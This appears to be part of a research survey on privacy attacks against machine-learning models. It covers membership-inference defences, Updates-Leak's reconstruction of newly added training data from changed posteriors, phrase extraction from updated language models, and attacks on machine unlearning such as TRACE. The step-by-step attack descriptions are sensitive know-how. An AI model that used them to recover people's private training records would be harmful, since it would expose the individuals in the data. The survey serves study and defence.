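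Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models to measure the true-positive rate for each photograph at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The average over the dataset was about 4%, but the rate for the most exposed photograph was 99.9%. The most exposed photographs tended to be odd or wrongly labelled, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck".

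Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 test records instead. For most defences, these were photographs with random wrong labels. A model can't infer such a label from other photographs. If it confidently labels a picture of a frog as a truck, it almost certainly trained on that picture with that label.

One of the defences they tested was RelaxLoss, which Dingfan Chen, Ning Yu and Fritz published in 2022. It also aims at overfitting. The owner chooses a target for the loss, and training proceeds normally as long as the average loss on a batch of records is above it. When the loss falls below the target, the next step pushes it back up. The model therefore never becomes extremely confident about its training data as a whole. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, with true-positive rates at 0.1% false positives:

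| Training method | Accuracy on new photographs | Ordinary photographs | Planted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for at least 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for about 92% accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

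RelaxLoss protects ordinary photographs as well as the second version of DP-SGD does, but it leaks almost eight times as much on the planted records, and the model is less accurate. One likely reason for the extra leakage is that RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, which can stay high while the model memorizes a few strange records in it. DP-SGD instead limits the influence of each record separately.

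Aerni and colleagues did not test dropout or model stacking, but they did test SELENA, the defence in their study most similar to stacking. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them, using for each record only the models that were not trained on it. It still leaked when a wrongly labelled photograph had a near-copy elsewhere in the data. Stacking would probably do no better on such records, because the model that trained on a record also helps to answer queries about it.

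### Measured risk or a guarantee

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that ordinary measures against overfitting protect well with little or no loss of accuracy, and that differential privacy may be unnecessary for a model that generalizes well. Aerni and colleagues recommend DP-SGD even to owners who don't need a formal guarantee. The two studies measured different things, and their results are compatible. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, measures against overfitting lowered LiRA's true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. But in the tests by Aerni and colleagues, RelaxLoss had a similar rate of 2.2% on ordinary photographs and still exposed 74% of the planted records, so a low average doesn't show whether the regularized models were safe for everyone.

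The repeated runs by Jebreel and colleagues suggest that regularization left a small number of photographs badly exposed. For 401 of the 50,000 photographs, there was at least one run of the 12 in which LiRA recognized the photograph in at least half of the 128 models trained on it and in none of the 128 trained without it. None of the 401 met this standard in every run, so the owner could not have relied on a single test run to identify them.

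Differential privacy guarantees these people protection only if ε is small. The versions of DP-SGD that did so well in the tests with planted records had an ε above 3,000 in one case and above 100 million in another, so the evidence that they protect people is experimental, as it is for dropout. Stronger guarantees reduce accuracy. Aerni and colleagues note that the papers proposing the defences they studied compared those defences with versions of DP-SGD that were at most 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The choice between a stronger guarantee and better accuracy is hardest for owners of small datasets, such as a hospital with few patients. Jebreel and colleagues warn that measures against overfitting may fail when data are scarce, and the noise in DP-SGD also reduces accuracy more when there are fewer records to average it out.

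## How Updates-Leak reads new training data from a model's changed answers

*Updates-Leak* uses the change in a model's answers after an update to infer the labels of the new records, which Salem and colleagues call the updating set, and then to reconstruct the records themselves. The attacker starts without a candidate record, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has one and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it.

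### From changed answers to a guess

All four attacks in the paper follow the same procedure:

1. The attacker picks 100 records at random from their own data and keeps them as a fixed set of test inputs.
2. Before the update, the attacker sends all 100 to the target and joins the posteriors into one list, y. With ten classes, the list has 1,000 numbers.
3. After the update, the attacker sends the same 100 records again and gets a second list, y′.
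4. The attacker subtracts one list from the other. The result, δ = y − y′, is the posterior difference.
5. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses δ into 64 numbers.
6. A second network, the decoder, turns these numbers into a guess about the updating set.

Suppose the target gives one of the test photographs a probability of 0.30 for "cat" before the update and 0.34 afterwards. The corresponding entry of δ is −0.04, which reveals little by itself. But if the entries for "cat" are negative for most of the 100 photographs, the new record was probably a cat.

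The encoder and decoder learn such patterns from examples, which the attacker gets from a shadow model. The attacker trains one shadow model and makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with a different small updating set. Each copy supplies one training example, consisting of a posterior difference and the data that caused it. Each update takes little compute because it is a single pass over at most 100 records. To test the attacks, Salem and colleagues made 1,000 updated copies of the target in the same way.

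Updates-Leak used CIFAR-10, MNIST and Insta-NY, a dataset of places in New York. Insta-NY describes each place by the number of Instagram check-ins it received in each hour of the week, and the model sorts the places into eight categories.

### One new record

The first attack infers the label of a single new record. Its accuracy was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on Insta-NY and 0.68 on MNIST, compared with about 0.10, 0.29 and 0.10 for guessing. An update with one record is a single training step, and it mainly makes the model more likely to predict that record's class. This is probably why the label is so easy to infer.

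The second attack reconstructs the record using an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The attacker trains an autoencoder on their own data, attaches its rebuilding half, the decoder, to the encoder for δ, and trains the two together. Because the decoder can already produce digits or photographs, this joint training only has to teach it which one to produce for a given δ.

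Salem and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the original, and compared it with the error of a random record from the same class. The attack's error was lower by a factor of 2.1 on both CIFAR-10 and Insta-NY, and the attack did 22% better on MNIST.

This baseline is weak because an attacker who knew the label could halve its error by always answering with the average of the class. The squared distance between two random records of a class is, on average, twice the squared distance between a record and the class average. The Updates-Leak attack did only slightly better than this class-average guess on CIFAR-10 and Insta-NY, and worse on MNIST. Salem and colleagues show randomly chosen MNIST reconstructions that resemble the originals in rotation and shape, so the attack may have recovered something about individual digits, but the error figures are not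 evidence of it.

### The labels of a larger set

The third attack estimates what share of the updating set belongs to each class, for sets of 10 or 100 records. For sets of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, it correctly identified the most common class 29% of the time, almost three times as often as random guessing would. The task is hard because each class has about ten photographs in such a set, and the most common class has only a few more than the next.

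Salem and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated shares are exactly right. The attack's divergence was 2.5 times lower than that of a randomly drawn set on CIFAR-10, 2 times lower on MNIST and 7.9 times lower on Insta-NY. But a random set has sampling errors, so answering "10% each" would give roughly half the random set's divergence on the two image datasets. The attack did about as well as that on MNIST, so by this measure it may have learned almost nothing there.

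### Reconstructing 100 records with CBM-GAN

The fourth attack is meant to reconstruct a whole updating set of 100 records. An autoencoder's decoder returns only one record, so Salem and colleagues designed the Conditional Best of Many GAN (CBM-GAN). A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random noise into artificial records and a discriminator that is trained to tell them from real ones. In CBM-GAN, the generator also receives the encoded posterior difference, so its output depends on the update.

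GANs of this kind often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of record. CBM-GAN counters this with a "Best Match" loss, which the paper prints as

L = Σ_x min_x̂ ‖x̂ − x‖² + Σ_x̂ log D(x̂)

Here x is a record in the updating set, x̂ is a generated record, and D(x̂) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x̂ is real. The first term is the sum of the squared distances from each record in the updating set to the closest generated record. The generator is trained to make this term small. If the updating set contains a 7 and a 1 and the generator draws only 7s, the 1 has no close match and the term stays large. The term does not depend on which noise produces which digit.

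The generator has to make the second term, log D, large. If the discriminator gives a generated record a 90% chance of being real, log D is about −0.1, and at 10% it is about −2.3. Updates-Leak also describes the generator as maximizing log D in its text. Minimizing the printed sum would therefore reward obvious fakes, so the second term should be subtracted if the loss is to be minimized.

Once CBM-GAN is trained, the attacker generates 20,000 records for the update under attack and groups them by similarity into 100 clusters. The record nearest the centre of each cluster becomes one reconstruction. To score the reconstructions, Salem and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each one with exactly one original so that the total error was as small as possible. A real attacker could not do this pairing, because it requires the originals.

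Updates-Leak compares the attack with two baselines. One clusters the attacker's own data into 100 groups without using the target model. For each original record, the other averages the attacker's records with the same label.

| Data | Attack's mean squared error | Gain over clustering | Gain over class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 20% | 60.1% |
| MNIST | 0.051 | 22% | 5.5% |
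| Insta-NY | 0.64 | 25% | 14% |

The comparison with clustering is the fairer one, because both methods benefit from the pairing. But squared error favours blurry images over sharp ones with the wrong details, and the generated CIFAR-10 images are blurry, so some of the gain may come from the generator's blurry style and not from the posterior difference. Salem and colleagues report no run with a meaningless posterior difference, which would have distinguished these two effects.

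### What the attacker needs

The attacks initially assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and has data from the same distribution. Salem and colleagues relaxed both assumptions on Insta-NY. Using a shadow model with one fewer hidden layer and half as many units in the others made the attacks less than 2% worse. Using check-ins from Los Angeles to attack the New York model weakened them more. Label accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.89, and the error of the 100-record reconstruction rose from 0.64 to 0.73, close to that of the New York class average. For a single record, the error rose from 0.68 to 1.1.

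The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the size of the updating set. An attacker who did not know it could infer the right size every time from CBM-GAN's clusters, but only had to choose between 10 and 100. Sending ten test inputs instead of 100 made single-record reconstruction 71% worse, while sending 1,000 or more hardly improved it.

The experiments cover a narrow range of updates. No updating set had more than 100 records, and the owner always trained on new data only. The models were small even for 2020, and the CIFAR-10 network had just two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters. The attacker had the model's answers from immediately before and after the update.

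Salem and colleagues tried one defence, adding random noise to the posteriors. This reduced the accuracy of label inference on CIFAR-10 by 17%, but the 100-record reconstruction stayed about as good as before. This may be because CBM-GAN already trains with noise in its input. They also proposed using differential privacy during the update, but did not test it.

### Text added to language models

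*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem for models that predict the next word. It cites *Updates-Leak* as concurrent work and does not build on its method. The attacker sees the probabilities that the old and new models give to every possible next word, and needs neither shadow models nor data resembling the target's.

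The attack gives each phrase a differential score, the sum of the increases in its words' probabilities. If the old model gives "plane" a probability of 0.1 after the preceding words and the new model gives it 0.6, the word adds 0.5 to the score. The attacker builds phrases word by word and keeps those with the highest scores.

In one test, the researchers trained a model on 20 million words and word fragments from Reddit, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. Starting from "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. A search using only the new model did not find it among the top 10,000 results. The phrase is an exact piece of the new data, unlike the reconstructions in *Updates-Leak*. Other high-scoring phrases never appeared in the messages and revealed only the messages'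 topic.

These experiments also cover updates that mix old and new data, which *Updates-Leak* left out. When the owner retrained from scratch, adding large amounts of harmless text hardly changed the score of a planted phrase. A further round of training on other text lowered the score much more, from 3.27 to 0.26 in one test, as long as the attacker never saw the version in between. Differential privacy stopped the search from finding a planted phrase, but with ε = 5 the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12%.

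### Data removed from a model

An update can also remove data. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for their records to be deleted, and removing a record's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning. The surest method is to retrain the model without the record. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that even retraining can expose the person who asked for the deletion. Backes, Humbert and Yang Zhang worked on both that paper and *ML-Leaks*.

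Chen and colleagues' attack uses membership inference. The attacker has a record, gets its posteriors from the models before and after the deletion, and uses them to decide whether the owner removed it. In discussing related work, Chen and colleagues criticize the reconstructions in *Updates-Leak*. They argue that a reconstruction that only resembles a record does not establish that the record was in the data, and that the published CIFAR-10 images are not very close to the originals. They also note that the pretrained autoencoder may bias the result.

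The table compares their attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model.

| Target model and data | Accuracy gap | AUC, original model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0.019 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.069 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.004 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Neural network, MNIST | 0.003 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
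| Neural network, CIFAR-10 (DenseNet) | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The decision tree was barely overfitted and leaked nothing until the deletion. Chen and colleagues conclude that deletion is especially risky for models that generalize well. Their results support this for decision trees and logistic regression, but the two neural networks with small accuracy gaps leaked almost nothing. Deleting records in groups weakened the attack. On Insta-NY with logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.972 for one record to 0.842 when the owner deleted 0.2% of the data at once.

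Returning only labels brought the attack close to chance, although Chen and colleagues warn that the sampling attack by Rahimian and colleagues could get around this defense. Differential privacy also worked in Chen and colleagues' tests on logistic regression.

Later attacks recover the deleted data itself, usually with access to the models' parameters, whereas *Updates-Leak* used only the models' answers. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.064 for deleted chest X-rays reconstructed using the models from before and after deletion, and 0.208 using the original model alone. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses differences in the parameters to infer which class an owner has removed, much as the first *Updates-Leak* attack infers the label of an added record. *DRAUN* (2025)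 cites earlier work that reconstructed deleted records exactly, even from simple linear regression models.

*TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from large language models. Its attacker has all the parameters from before and after the deletion but knows nothing about the text. The attack builds on earlier reconstructions of deleted images and works in three steps:

1. The attacker compares the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the models represent each token (a word or part of one). Tokens whose embeddings have changed become the candidates.
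2. The attacker joins candidates into many possible openings. The best ones read fluently and are much more probable under the old model than under the new one.
3. The attacker extends these openings into full texts, using the same score.

On TOFU, a standard test of unlearning, the attack reconstructed 90% to 96% of the deleted texts word for word from LLaMA2-7B and 65% to 71% from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, depending on which of six unlearning methods the owner had used. The models had learned the texts in a separate round of training just before the deletion, which probably made reconstruction easier. All six methods adjust the existing model. Full retraining from a new random start would change every embedding, so the attack's first step would no longer narrow down the candidates.

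Full retraining carries a different risk. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a handful of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions. This exposes people who never requested a deletion, even though these tasks can be computed securely as long as nobody deletes data.

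### Following a model through many updates

Owners often update a model many times, and some keep the old versions available. OpenAI, for example, lets customers query dated versions of its models separately. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) prove, for the simple case of computing an average, that an attacker who can access every version can mount a stronger attack than one who can access only the last. The strength of their attack depends on the results just before and just after the target record is added, the same two moments that *Updates-Leak* compares.

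Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, use the sequence of model versions to infer when a record entered the training data and when it left. They cite *Updates-Leak* as a precedent for their assumptions about the attacker, who again sees only outputs. The attacker updates a shadow model many times, records how its confidence in each record changes between versions, and trains a neural network for sequences to identify the versions at which a record enters or leaves. The timing itself can be sensitive. If a service trains on its users' queries, the period in which someone's health questions were in the data may show when they were ill.

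Fu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, over 40 updates that each affected 1% of the training data. When the attack identified a record as part of a version's training data, it was right 96% to 99% of the time, and it found 75% to 92% of the versions that contained the record. A method that compares only neighbouring versions did far worse. Missing versions weakened the attack. On a model with 70 million parameters, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90% to 73% when the attacker saw half the versions and to 48% when the attacker saw a quarter.

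In the main experiments with smaller models, every test record had been in the training data at some point, so the scores don't measure how often the attack would wrongly flag a record the owner never used. The models used to test defences were also heavily overfitted. One text classifier was right on 99% of its training data and 43% of new data. Returning only labels lowered the attack's F1 score on that model only slightly, from 91% to 88%, while 50% dropout lowered it to 58%. Differential privacy with a total ε of 10 across all updates lowered it to 17%, but also reduced the classifier's accuracy on new data from 43% to 38%. On CIFAR-10, the same privacy setting reduced accuracy from 72% to 41%.
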